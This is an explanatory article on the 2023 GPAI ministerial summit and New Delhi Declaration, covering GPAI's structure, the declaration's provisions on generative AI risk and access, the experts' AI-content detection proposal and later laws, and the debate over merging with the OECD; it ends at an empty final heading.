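# The 2023 GPAI New Delhi Summit and the New Delhi Declaration

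## What GPAI was and what happened in New Delhi

On 13 December 2023, ministers from 28 countries and the European Union met in New Delhi and adopted a declaration on artificial intelligence (AI). They met as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which governments had launched in June 2020 to link AI research with government practice. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) has 14 paragraphs over about two pages. It states the ministers' positions on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code, such as ChatGPT), wider access to the computing power and data that AI research needs, and the future of GPAI.

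The meeting is worth revisiting mainly for what GPAI's members promised about the organisation. They dedicated themselves to strengthening its "independent and unique identity", but seven months later GPAI announced an "integrated partnership" with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries. GPAI's members included the United States, the European Union, Japan and India, but not China, so what became of it is some evidence of how far a voluntary club of governments can get with AI.

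### From a proposed panel to a partnership

The idea came from Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and French President Emmanuel Macron, who announced in June 2018 that they wanted an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The mandate published by Trudeau's office said the panel would help guide AI policy by writing reports and assessments at its members' request. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the panel was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose scientists assess climate research for governments.

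By May 2019 Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, and Canada and France planned to launch the panel at that year's G7 summit in Biarritz (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). According to Brookings, the United States was the only G7 member that did not back the proposal at Biarritz, and it joined in 2020 partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration also did not want it to echo the IPCC, and the panel became a partnership. American officials favoured placing it at the OECD and basing it on the OECD Recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles from 2019. This is one think tank's reading of American motives, and the founders wrote only of "shared democratic values" in their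 public statement.

That statement, the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is dated 15 June 2020. The 15 founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*, which is later, lists ten more members, eight of them EU countries and the others Brazil and Israel. In November 2022 GPAI's ministers brought the total to 29 by welcoming Argentina, Serbia, Türkiye and Senegal, the only African member.

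China has never been a member of GPAI, and the current member list in OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* does not include it. The 2023 rules did not exclude China by name, but they required applicants to endorse the values of the OECD Recommendation on AI. Before voting on an applicant, existing members also considered how actively it promoted responsible AI "grounded in human rights".

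### How it worked in 2023

At the time of the summit, GPAI operated under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which members had revised in Tokyo the year before. These rules assigned decisions to governments and most of the work to outside experts.

Governments were represented in a council that met in two forms. Ministers met once a year as the Ministerial Council, which admitted new members, approved themes for the experts and could issue public statements. Officials met three times a year as the Executive Council, which approved budgets and projects and appointed the experts. Both decided by a two-thirds majority and voted only if a member objected to a proposal.

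The experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group. GPAI (2021) put their number at 100 to 150, from science, industry, civil society, trade unions, international organisations and governments. They served unpaid and as individuals, and GPAI expected each to contribute about six to eight hours a month. Four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

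Working groups proposed projects, and a Steering Committee with six government seats and six expert seats fitted the proposals into a work plan. Once the Executive Council approved the plan, the groups did the work and published the results on the experts' own responsibility. In October 2023 the head of the secretariat, Alan Paic, described two recent reports to a United Nations conference, whose raw captions are available as Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023). One was about generative AI and jobs. In the other, the experts argued that anyone who releases a new foundation model (a large general model on which others build applications) should also supply a way to detect the text it produces.

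Two nationally funded institutes, the Expert Support Centres, helped the experts with staff and administration. The Montreal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre supported the other two. Japan had proposed a third centre in Tokyo. Yoichi Iida, a senior Japanese official, told the same conference that the Executive Council had generally welcomed the proposal.

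A secretariat in Paris served the governments' side of GPAI. The OECD hosted it under an agreement with GPAI's members, who were expected to pay for it in equal shares. OECD staff also had the right to attend every GPAI meeting as a permanent observer, and GPAI's statement of values was an OECD text. The two organisations were still formally separate, and GPAI's rules required every publication to carry a disclaimer that GPAI "is a separate entity from the OECD". The hosting agreement was close to expiring when ministers met in New Delhi.

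Under GPAI's terms of reference, membership carried no legally binding rights or obligations, domestic or international. The most severe penalty for a member that failed to meet its commitments was expulsion by a two-thirds vote of the ministers. The members had also narrowed GPAI's remit since Canada and France proposed it in 2018. It was to concentrate on applying AI principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and to stay out of national defence. A declaration by its ministers was therefore a statement of intent that did not require any government to change a law or spend money.

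### Three days at Bharat Mandapam

GPAI held a summit every year. Canada organised the first from Montreal in December 2020, online because of the pandemic. The experts met in person for the first time in Paris in 2021, and Tokyo hosted the next summit in November 2022. The ministers issued their first declaration in Tokyo, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022) notes. Iida later explained that Japan had seen a weakness in GPAI's outreach to the rest of the world and meant the declaration as one remedy. The New Delhi Declaration was the second ministerial declaration.

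The New Delhi summit ran from 12 to 14 December 2023 at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. The Indian government counted around 30 sessions in its closing release, which survives in a repost, India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023). The official programme from GPAI (2023) lists more than that, with 26 numbered side events, nine further events by the experts and four working-group sessions, besides the meetings of GPAI's governing bodies.

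Those governing meetings were closed to the public. The Executive Council met on the evening of 12 December, the experts held their plenary late the next morning, the ministers met that afternoon, and the Steering Committee met on the 14th. One side event, also by invitation only, followed up on the AI Safety Summit that Britain had held at Bletchley Park six weeks earlier.

The public part was closer to a trade fair and conference, and some of it was streamed live. Panels covered health care, farming, climate, copyright and large language models, among other topics. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, formally opened the summit late on the first afternoon. He called for a global framework for the ethical use of AI and walked through an exhibition of AI companies. At a "pitch fest", GPAI's experts presented ten of their projects to a jury. The organisers had intended the event to attract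 donors for the projects.

The Indian government put attendance at more than 22,000 people, over 15,000 of them online, which leaves roughly 7,000 in person over three days. Informatics' *GPAI 2023* (2024) gives the same figures, but Informatics is a government magazine, so this is hardly an independent count. The article also reports more than 150 "global AI experts", a number that probably includes speakers of all kinds. Before the summit, the prime minister's office had expected some 50 GPAI experts and 150 speakers, according to PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate the annual Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) summit* (2023).

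The ministers' meeting on 13 December was scheduled from 3 to 6 p.m. but seems to have run longer. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, said afterwards that it lasted about four and a half hours and that all 29 members adopted the declaration unanimously, according to the news agency report *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (Rediff, 2023). *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (Jain, 2023) gives the length as four hours.

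The rules required only a two-thirds majority, not unanimity. Members voted only if someone objected, so "unanimous" most likely means that nobody objected to the final text. What they argued about beforehand is harder to establish, because the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* page has a summary record for a later meeting in Belgrade but only the declaration itself for New Delhi.

### Who held the chair

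Indian officials and newspapers often described India as the chair of GPAI in 2023, but in the declaration the ministers praised progress "under the leadership of Japan". Both descriptions have a basis in how the chair rotated.

Three members shared the chair in staggered one-year terms. A country served first as Incoming Support Chair, then as Lead Chair, which presided over GPAI, and finally as Outgoing Support Chair. In late 2022 the members elected India Incoming Support Chair, with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes. The headline of Business Today's *India to assume the chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is probably one source of the confusion over when India became Lead Chair, although the article itself lists Japan as Lead Council Chair. According to the Indian government page *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Digital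 India, India was incoming chair in 2023 and Lead Chair in 2024, and was to be outgoing chair in 2025.

The summit that closed Japan's year as Lead Chair took place in India because a Lead Chair hosts its summit on the first day of its term, as Iida explained at the Internet Governance Forum in October 2023. Japan's term began at the Tokyo summit in November 2022 and ended at the New Delhi summit in December 2023, when India's began. The ministers in New Delhi thanked Japan as the outgoing chair, just as GPAI's ministers in Tokyo had credited France with the leadership for 2022.

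### Four texts with the same city in their name

The official title of the December 2023 text is "2023 Ministerial Declaration". The Indian government and the press called it the "New Delhi Declaration", which can lead readers to confuse it with three other documents.

| Text | Date | Who issued it | Connection with GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration | September 2023 | Leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies | GPAI's ministers acknowledged a GPAI contribution to it in their own text |
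| 2023 Declaration | 13 December 2023 | GPAI's Ministerial Council | The subject of the preceding pages |
| 2024 Declaration | July 2024 | GPAI | Announced the integrated partnership with the OECD |
| AI Impact Summit declaration | February 2026 | Participants in the AI Impact Summit | A separate process; GPAI's council met alongside |

The two GPAI texts are the easiest to mix up, because the July 2024 text does have the city in its title. In it, GPAI (2024) recalled the earlier promise of a "unique and independent identity" and announced the new arrangement with the OECD. A reference to "the GPAI New Delhi Declaration" without a year could mean either text.

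The 2026 text came out of a different series of meetings, which began at Bletchley Park. India again used Bharat Mandapam, this time for a five-day event. The Government of India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026) describes its close. Representatives of more than 100 countries came, according to the National e-Governance Division's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). GPAI's council also met in New Delhi that week, on 20 February, but only "on the margins" of the summit (GPAI, 2026). Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired the council meeting and issued a separate statement.

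## What the declaration says about generative AI and access to AI

Much of the declaration is about GPAI itself, but paragraph 6 covers the risks of AI, and paragraphs 7, 8, 9 and 14 cover who gets to build and use it. In the other paragraphs, GPAI's ministers restated their shared principles (paragraph 2), thanked the chairs, experts and organisers (4, 5 and 10), and discussed GPAI's publicity, its ties with other forums and its independence (11 to 13). In paragraph 3 they promised to keep working on safe AI "within our respective jurisdictions", which left regulation to each government.

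The declaration gives more space to access to AI than to the harms of generative AI, and it makes no commitment on either that an outsider could later check. One view at the summit was that governments urgently needed to limit the harm from generative AI, which had reached a mass public with ChatGPT a year earlier. Another was that most countries lacked the computing power, data and skills to take part in AI at all, and that GPAI's main job was to help them. Modi argued for both in his opening speech.

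### The risks in paragraph 6

In paragraph 6 the ministers recognised the "rapid pace of improvement in advanced AI systems" and listed their concerns: misinformation and disinformation, job losses, opaque or unfair systems, risks to intellectual property and personal data, and threats to human rights and democracy. They made no requests of the companies that build generative AI. The term "generative AI" appears only once in the declaration, at the end of paragraph 6, as one of the "contemporary AI issues" in which GPAI has a "pivotal role" to play "through applied AI projects".

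The strongest argument for reading the declaration as mainly about harm is that people could already see these problems in 2023, and 29 members agreed on the list. Modi put the stakes much higher, warning that AI could play "the greatest role in destroying the 21st century", according to the English text of his speech on PMIndia. He named deepfakes, cyberattacks, data theft and terrorists with AI-equipped weapons.

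The ministers' list looks mild compared with the one that many of the same governments had signed six weeks earlier at Bletchley Park. There, the UK government (2023) brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave the developers of such models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and evaluation. The signatories wanted to prevent misuse and "issues of control", and they were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

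GPAI (2024) published a longer list seven months after the New Delhi summit, and it moved part of the way towards Bletchley.

| Concern | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | GPAI, December 2023 | GPAI, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Yes, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | No | Yes, without examples |
| Loss of control over AI | Yes | No | No |
| False or misleading information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
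| Jobs | No | "Unemployment" | "Transforming the future of work" |
| Intellectual property | No | Yes | Yes |
| Children's wellbeing, the environment | No | No | Yes |
| Unequal access between countries | As an aim | As a need for "equitable access to resources" | As a risk of "widening digital divides" |

No public record explains why the ministers left out misuse and loss of control in December 2023. Disagreement seems an unlikely reason, since many of them had just accepted both as risks at Bletchley. They may have wanted to leave frontier models to the Bletchley process, which they acknowledged in paragraph 12, and limit GPAI to applied work. Their list also begins with "This includes", so it was not meant to be complete.

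### The experts' work on generative AI

GPAI's experts had already begun the kind of project that paragraph 6 describes. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), members from the United States asked for a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to existing problems. The experts' chair, Inma Martinez, convened the working-group chairs and the support centres in January 2023, and they organised a town hall on 15 May where governments could question the experts. Members asked about copyright, liability, gaps in existing law, and how to tell machine-made content from human work.

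Four days later, G7 leaders began a three-day meeting in Hiroshima. They launched the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree on common guidance for advanced AI, and called on GPAI to support it with practical projects. The experts described this as a follow-up to their town hall, but governments usually negotiate such texts for weeks, so a meeting four days earlier is unlikely to have been the main cause. By November the experts counted 18 "solutions" to the G7's ten areas of concern in their pipeline.

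In September, 80 people from 18 countries met in Montreal to design further projects. The organisers had planned two tracks on generative AI and one on climate change, but cancelled the climate track because too few people were interested. Climate was one of GPAI's four official priorities, so the cancellation is some evidence that generative AI was crowding out other work among GPAI's most active participants.

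The town hall also produced a proposal for Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), the first project to span all four working groups. The experts submitted it for approval at the New Delhi summit. The ministers did not mention it in their declaration, but it went ahead under the 2024 work plan. The new support centre in Tokyo made it a "core mission", according to *SAFE Project*, a page from NICT, the Japanese research institute that runs the centre.

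SAFE led to two reports, GPAI's *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (March 2025) and *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (June 2025). They were the most direct result of the 2023 town hall, and the first came nearly two years after it. According to a notice on both, the member governments of GPAI and the OECD had not approved them, because the experts had planned the work before the two bodies joined. *AI safety solutions mapping* describes how a school of government in Dubai has since expanded the original proposal into a project that matches AI risks with tools for dealing with them.

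### A detector for every model

In July 2023, a separate group of experts working on social media made a more specific proposal in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2023). As a legal condition of releasing any new state-of-the-art foundation model, its developer would have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting the model's output, and then offer the detector to the public free of charge. The co-authors included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

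They placed the duty on developers for a technical reason, which they set out most clearly in a journal version that October. As models improve, their output contains fewer clues to its origin. A detector that works only from the finished text or image will therefore get worse over time, and reliable detection depends on building support for it into the generator. Only the developer can do that. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (2023), described three methods:

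- The model could add a watermark, a hidden pattern that a matching detector can find. In text this can be a slight preference for certain words.
- The detector could look for statistical features that are typical of the model's output.
- The company could keep a private log of everything its model generates, and the detector would search the log as a plagiarism checker does.

The authors thought the log deserved more attention because it seemed harder to defeat by rewording. But it would require companies to store everything their users generate, which is a privacy problem.

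A teacher, for example, would upload an essay to the detector. For a short text, the detector would return a probability that the model had written it, with a margin of error. For a very short text, it might give no result. In a longer text, it would mark the passages that were probably AI-generated. Since the teacher would not know which model to check for, another tool would query the detectors of all the popular models at once. Developers would have to test their detectors on human and AI-generated samples not used to train the detectors.

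The precedent was OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 between February and November 2019. During that time, OpenAI and outside partners studied misuse, including whether people or software could recognise the model's text. People were poor at this, while trained classifiers were about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words. The classifiers' accuracy fell as low as 74% for versions of GPT-2 that the researchers had customised for a particular subject. OpenAI did not repeat the exercise in this form for later models.

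The paper acknowledges that rewording software can remove a watermark and that every new detection method will invite new ways around it. Detectors also miss some AI-generated content and flag some human work as AI-generated, and the paper leaves regulators to decide how many of these errors are acceptable. Freely downloadable models are harder to police because copies spread, although most derive from a small number of well-known ones.

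The ministers did not take up the proposal in New Delhi. They applauded the experts' contributions in general terms in paragraph 5 and promised to adopt "relevant projects", subject to "country-specific contexts and priorities". The experts continued their work anyway, and Le Peuch, in *2023 GPAI Summit* (2024), listed watermarking "or other techniques" as the next phase of the social media project.

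### From proposal to law

By December 2026 something close to this detector was a legal duty in the European Union and, for some kinds of content, in California.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their sound, image, video and text output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code, published in June 2026, is a voluntary guide to compliance. Companies that follow it apply at least two layers of marking, normally data attached to the file and an invisible watermark. They also provide a detector that is free in principle, though the law firm Freshfields notes an exception for providers with fewer than a million monthly users and high running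 costs.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same month. The amended version, which became law on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026), requires providers to offer a free public tool for checking whether their system created or altered an image, video or recording. The legislature dropped an earlier threshold of one million monthly users. The act does not cover text, the main subject of the GPAI report.

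Both laws require less than the original proposal, since neither requires a company to demonstrate its detector before releasing a model. The European duty also applies only "as far as this is technically feasible".

It is hard to judge how much credit GPAI's experts deserve. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024), by Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, describes their proposal as "influential" in shaping new rules in the EU and the United States. They were assessing their own work, however, and the idea did not begin with them. Their first report noted that the European Parliament had voted for a disclosure duty on foundation models in June 2023, a month before the report came out, and that China had required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2022. The best evidence for their influence is that Dino Pedreschi, who co-led the GPAI project, later became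 one of three chairs of the group that wrote the marking and detection rules in the EU code. But the three chairs credited California's law with an "instrumental role" in that work, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the Office of Senator Josh Becker. GPAI's experts probably helped advance the idea, and legislatures then acted on it without any decision by GPAI's governments.

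The case for a rule that binds every company has become stronger since 2023. In a 2024 article, Knott and colleagues cited a press report that OpenAI had built a detector for ChatGPT's text that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, and had debated for two years whether to release it. In a survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had reliable detection and a competitor did not. A company that acts alone may therefore lose customers, but this risk is much smaller if its competitors must do the same.

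It is less clear that detectors will stop people who mean to deceive. Paul Friedl pointed out in *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that a detector open to everyone is also open to people who want to practise evading it. They can strip out the marks or use a system that never adds them. Forensic tools, which look for signs of AI in unmarked content, might catch some of this, but the law firm Slaughter and May explains that the EU code makes them optional because they are not yet mature enough. The new rules will probably help teachers and ordinary readers more than they help counter organised disinformation, which the ministers in New Delhi had put near the top of their list.

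### The case for widening access

Access to AI takes up more of the declaration. In paragraph 7 the ministers listed the resources AI research needs: computing, "high-quality diverse datasets", algorithms, software and testbeds (facilities for trying systems out). Paragraph 8 covers skills, infrastructure, policies and risk management, "including among low and middle-income countries". In paragraph 9 the ministers made agriculture a new priority for GPAI, with aims that included raising yields, improving soil health, coping with drought and giving farm workers more say. In paragraph 14 they committed to making GPAI's membership more diverse, with a focus on low and middle-income countries.

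Modi made the moral argument for this in his speech. He said unequal access to technology had made societies more unequal in the last century, and humanity should not repeat the mistake with AI. His practical argument was that people in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) would accept AI if they had a real part in developing it. The summit agenda from GPAI (2023) reflected the same aim, with a session on how governments could pool resources for AI through bodies such as GPAI.

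GPAI's experts had reached a similar conclusion by considering safety. After the town hall, they recommended giving scientists and developers access to resources, to complement the commercial development of generative AI. They argued that it was in society's interest for people who could assess AI responsibly to be able to build it too, which would make wider access a way of limiting harm.

The two aims can also conflict. Knott and colleagues expected a detection rule to be easiest to enforce if only the largest companies or public bodies could build the best models, and harder to enforce as more groups learned to build them. Modi's worry about terrorists getting AI tools also suggests a risk in wider access. The ministers wanted "risk-proportionate" applications in farming and risk management in general, but they did not discuss whether some resources are too dangerous to share.

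The access paragraphs are also long but weakly worded. In paragraph 7, the ministers supported India's intention to promote collaboration "among GPAI Members" by supporting projects "aimed at promoting" access, in compliance with intellectual property and data protection law, but they did not promise access to anyone. Under paragraph 6, equitable access to resources "must be considered, accounted for, or addressed", which a government could satisfy just by considering it. New members would still have to fit GPAI's "shared values".

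The declaration sets no funding amount or deadline for any of this. India is the only country with a task of its own, and there the ministers supported work it already planned to do as Lead Chair.

Money was the obvious obstacle. Canada and France paid for the experts' basic programme of projects, but new proposals needed extra funding. The 2024 work plan included a proposal from the Montreal workshop called "Coordinating Compute Access", which closely matched paragraph 7. In November 2023 no member government had yet adopted and funded it. The ministers could have named a sponsor in New Delhi but did not. Modi announced a mission to build up AI computing capacity, but it was a national programme for Indian start-ups and innovators.

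### What the speakers said and what the ministers adopted

Modi asked for far more in his opening speech than the ministers adopted the next day. He wanted countries to complete his global framework "within a given time limit", and he wanted it to include protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools". The declaration contains no such framework, time limit or testing protocol. Paragraph 8 comes closest, supporting the development of "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms".

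Modi asked the experts whether software watermarks could show that a piece of information was AI-generated. The ministers did not mention watermarks or terrorism in the declaration, although GPAI's remit excluded national defence in any case. They did address his concern for poorer countries, in paragraphs 7, 8 and 14. They also included farming, a subject on which he had described a new chatbot for Indian farmers.

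Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, told the press that the declaration would lead to AI applications "in healthcare, agriculture and other areas". The declaration has a paragraph on agriculture but does not mention health care, which was already one of GPAI's priorities. Rediff Money's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), a news agency story, began with a commitment to "drive a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI". The ministers wrote only that GPAI should play "a key role in global cooperation on AI innovation and governance".

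The gap is wider on regulation. Chandrasekhar wanted detailed rules in place by the time GPAI's countries met in Korea the next year, according to Firstpost's *GPAI 2023* (2023). He probably meant the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which was part of the Bletchley series, not a GPAI meeting. Jain also reported that a task force or smaller group of members would draw up broad principles and guardrails over the following months, perhaps followed by a mid-term meeting. None of this is in the declaration. Members may have discussed it in their closed session, but journalists could not at first check whether the declaration included it, because the text was not yet public when Jain's article went to press.

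## The dispute over whether GPAI should stand apart from the OECD

The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that kept GPAI's secretariat at the OECD was due to end in December 2023, less than three weeks after the ministers met in New Delhi. GPAI's members negotiated over a replacement that year but could not conclude one, so they took a six-month extension to 30 June 2024. The main public record, a concept note that the secretariat wrote for members (GPAI, 2024), does not explain why the talks failed. CEIMIA, GPAI's support centre in Montreal, described them in its *Activity Report* (2025) as negotiations between GPAI's members and the OECD, so the disagreement was probably not only among the members.

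The ministers' declaration does not mention the hosting problem. In paragraph 13 they promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and to position it as a "nodal initiative" in global cooperation on AI. In Indian government English, a nodal agency leads on a subject and coordinates the other agencies, but most other readers would probably take the word to mean one node in a network. In the same paragraph, the ministers supported more work with the OECD and other bodies to "avoid duplication of efforts". Governments that wanted GPAI to move out of the OECD and governments that wanted the two to merge could both sign this text.

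### What members and experts wanted

At the press conference on the summit, the French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that over the next few months members would discuss "how we can pool some of our expert resources with that of the OECD", according to France Alumni India's *Visit of Jean-Noël Barrot to India* (2023). He thought this would extend GPAI's reach. He also wanted GPAI to be "THE platform" where its members could find the experts' solutions, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two aims. Pooling some experts is well short of a merger, so his remarks do not show which option France later preferred.

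Japan was concerned with the role of GPAI's experts. Iida had told the Internet Governance Forum two months earlier that GPAI's strength was its "expert-led structure", and that governments should support the experts' projects. He therefore proposed a third support centre, in Tokyo. He also wanted closer links between GPAI and other international work on AI, but did not say where the secretariat should be.

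Indian officials wanted GPAI to become the world's central forum on AI, with more members from the Global South. In late 2022 Abhishek Singh, the chief executive of Digital India, promised that developing countries' concerns would be "put on par with those of developed countries", as Parthasarathy reported in *As New Chair Of The Global Partnership On AI* (2022). His colleague Kavita Bhatia told the Internet Governance Forum in 2023 that India wanted GPAI to be the point of contact for AI standards and frameworks, much as the World Health Organization is for health. The comparison was ambitious, since nearly every country belongs to the WHO and GPAI had 29 members. India's aim did not settle whether GPAI should stand apart from the OECD. Joining the OECD would bring in more countries at once, but most of them would be rich.

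Many of the experts had joined expecting to advise governments on policy, but some governments wanted only practical tools from them.

No government seems to have argued in public for taking the secretariat out of the OECD. But some members must have taken the idea seriously, because it was one of the two options a working group put forward in March 2024.

### Who controlled the work

In the most detailed analysis of GPAI's troubles, published by Brookings in September 2024, Andrew Wyckoff argued that GPAI had struggled with its structure, budget and mission, and that the merger would fix all three.

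Wyckoff is not a neutral judge of this. For more than a decade he directed the OECD's science, technology and innovation directorate, which hosted GPAI and produced the OECD's AI principles, according to his Brookings profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*. He retired in July 2023, according to his OECD profile, also titled *Andrew Wyckoff*. His career gave him an inside view of GPAI, but when he praises the OECD's record on AI, he is partly praising his own. His factual claims are more useful than his verdict, and readers can check some of them against other sources.

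He wrote that Canada and France had welcomed the administrative convenience of the OECD but wanted an independent institution that they would lead. The two countries in effect oversaw all the substantive work through their centres in Montreal and Paris. Other members felt little ownership of it, and neither the OECD nor institutes elsewhere had a clear way to contribute.

The Montreal centre's figures give this some support. One of its five strategic objectives was to showcase AI work from Quebec and the rest of Canada, and 56% of the projects it supported involved experts or organisations from there. That goal is reasonable for a centre with Canadian funding, but odd for the staff of an international partnership. But the centre also counted 23 governments among its collaborators, and officials from GPAI's member governments approved the projects and appointed the experts. The two centres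 may have had influence rather than control. The members also approved the Tokyo centre in December 2023, which reduced the founders' influence before anyone had chosen a merger.

Moving to the OECD also raised a question of control. In June 2024, when the plan was nearly final, one member, which the secretariat did not name, asked for clearer wording that all members would be on an "equal footing" and would oversee the budget. Six of GPAI's countries were outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore). They had an obvious reason to ask, because they were about to join a body that would run on the OECD's rules and whose budget would form part of the OECD's own.

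### Who paid

GPAI's members each contributed EUR 54,000 a year to the secretariat, or about EUR 1.6 million in total if all 29 paid. Wyckoff estimated that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. Canada and France paid for their centres separately, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the common budget still appears to have been small. According to Wyckoff, the founders had attracted members by letting them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover, and GPAI lost its early momentum.

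Wyckoff also claimed that foreign governments found it "nearly impossible" to give money to the Canadian and French centres. This seems too strong, since the Montreal centre received C$5.4 million from the United Kingdom for work on data justice, data trusts and a carbon-neutrality database, and C$1.5 million from Singapore for a project on privacy technology. The centre is a non-profit, not a government department, which may have made this easier. But all of that money was for particular projects, so it does little to weaken his broader point that GPAI lacked a stable budget.

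GPAI was trying to raise money from more of its members without merging with the OECD. Paic, the head of the secretariat, said in October 2023 that a new seed fund, open to contributions from all members, would complement the money from Canada and France. It is hard to know whether governments would have paid into it.

The case for the merger was probably strongest on funding, where the OECD had a much simpler solution. Its members' regular contributions would cover most of the cost of a joint secretariat, and countries outside the OECD would pay a lower fee than before. The OECD's financial rules would apply automatically, so the members no longer needed a new hosting agreement like the one they had failed to conclude in 2023.

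### Policy advice or practical tools

Wyckoff thought the confusion over GPAI's mission was its most basic problem. Canada and France originally wanted a body that would guide AI policy, and in 2019 France still expected it to propose guidelines for AI development. Experts joined on that understanding. But the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that governments should make policy, at places like the OECD and the European Commission. They thought GPAI should supply technical tools to help put policies into practice. Wyckoff wrote that the misunderstanding frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs".

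By 2023 the experts' chair, at least, had accepted the narrower job. Martinez told the Internet Governance Forum that the members had asked the experts for solutions that people could implement. One of her examples was the project on detecting AI-generated content, which she described as "Not a policy, not a framework". Yet the experts on that project had just proposed a policy, a new legal duty for developers, so the separation between policy and practical work was hard to maintain even for people who agreed with it.

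The OECD was supposed to be the policy body, but it had also moved into GPAI's area. With help from its own network of experts, it had produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems, work on tracking AI incidents and the beginnings of a toolkit for trustworthy AI. Wyckoff argued that this record drew experts towards the OECD. The Montreal centre would dispute that GPAI had little to show, since it counted 34 applied products from 28 projects, some of them its own and not GPAI's. That count does not show whether anyone used the products, though. Either way, two bodies with many of the same members were doing overlapping work from Paris, which was a good reason to join them.

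### Whether a club with OECD principles can be inclusive

Barrot wanted GPAI to be "inclusive" and open to "likeminded partners" who shared a commitment to democracy. The ministers promised a more diverse membership on a similar condition, that members hold GPAI's "shared values", which came from the OECD Recommendation on AI. Countries unwilling to endorse an OECD text could not join GPAI even while it was formally independent, so leaving the OECD would not have removed this barrier unless members also changed their rules.

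Wyckoff considered GPAI's growth from 15 to 29 members its clearest success. He argued that the merged body, with 44 countries, would be "diverse enough to avoid criticism that it lacks 'inclusivity'" and still small enough to act. He thought a global body should not give up speed and capacity to be more inclusive, and that it could add members over time.

His argument works better from the OECD's side than from GPAI's. The OECD's AI work gained six countries from outside its membership, but those countries' share of GPAI fell from 21% (6 of 28) to 14% (6 of 44). The OECD has some less wealthy members, and the merger also brought in Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, but it added no countries from Africa, where Senegal was still the only member. India had promised developing countries an equal voice, but the immediate effect of the merger was to put GPAI's existing members from outside the OECD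 in a smaller minority.

The better argument for the merger on this point concerned future members. OECD (2024) said the partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies committed to the OECD Recommendation, and a lower fee would make joining easier for them.

### What a separate GPAI could have protected

Published criticism of the merger is scarce, and nobody seems to have answered Wyckoff at similar length. This may be only because few people outside the governments were following the talks. There is still a serious case against the merger, mostly concerning the experts.

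Under the old rules, the experts published on their own responsibility, so in July 2023 they could propose a legal duty on AI companies without asking 29 governments to agree. The merger plan required member governments to approve by consensus anything published under GPAI's own name. It seems unlikely that 44 governments would have approved the detection report as written. Experts could still publish independent work under a related brand, but without money from the common budget.

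If GPAI's main value was its "expert-led structure", as Iida had said, this was a real loss. A separate secretariat would have answered only to GPAI's members and could have kept the old arrangement. The governments could also have dealt with some of GPAI's other problems one at a time, for instance by adding support centres (as they did in Tokyo) or setting up the seed fund.

Wyckoff would answer that freedom to publish is worth little if governments ignore the results. He expected the merger to let GPAI's work feed directly into the OECD's policy recommendations. The ministers in New Delhi did not take up the detection proposal, which supports his view. Experts who had wanted to shape policy might therefore gain influence from the merger while losing some independence. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often governments would block or weaken reports they would otherwise have ignored.

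### How the members chose

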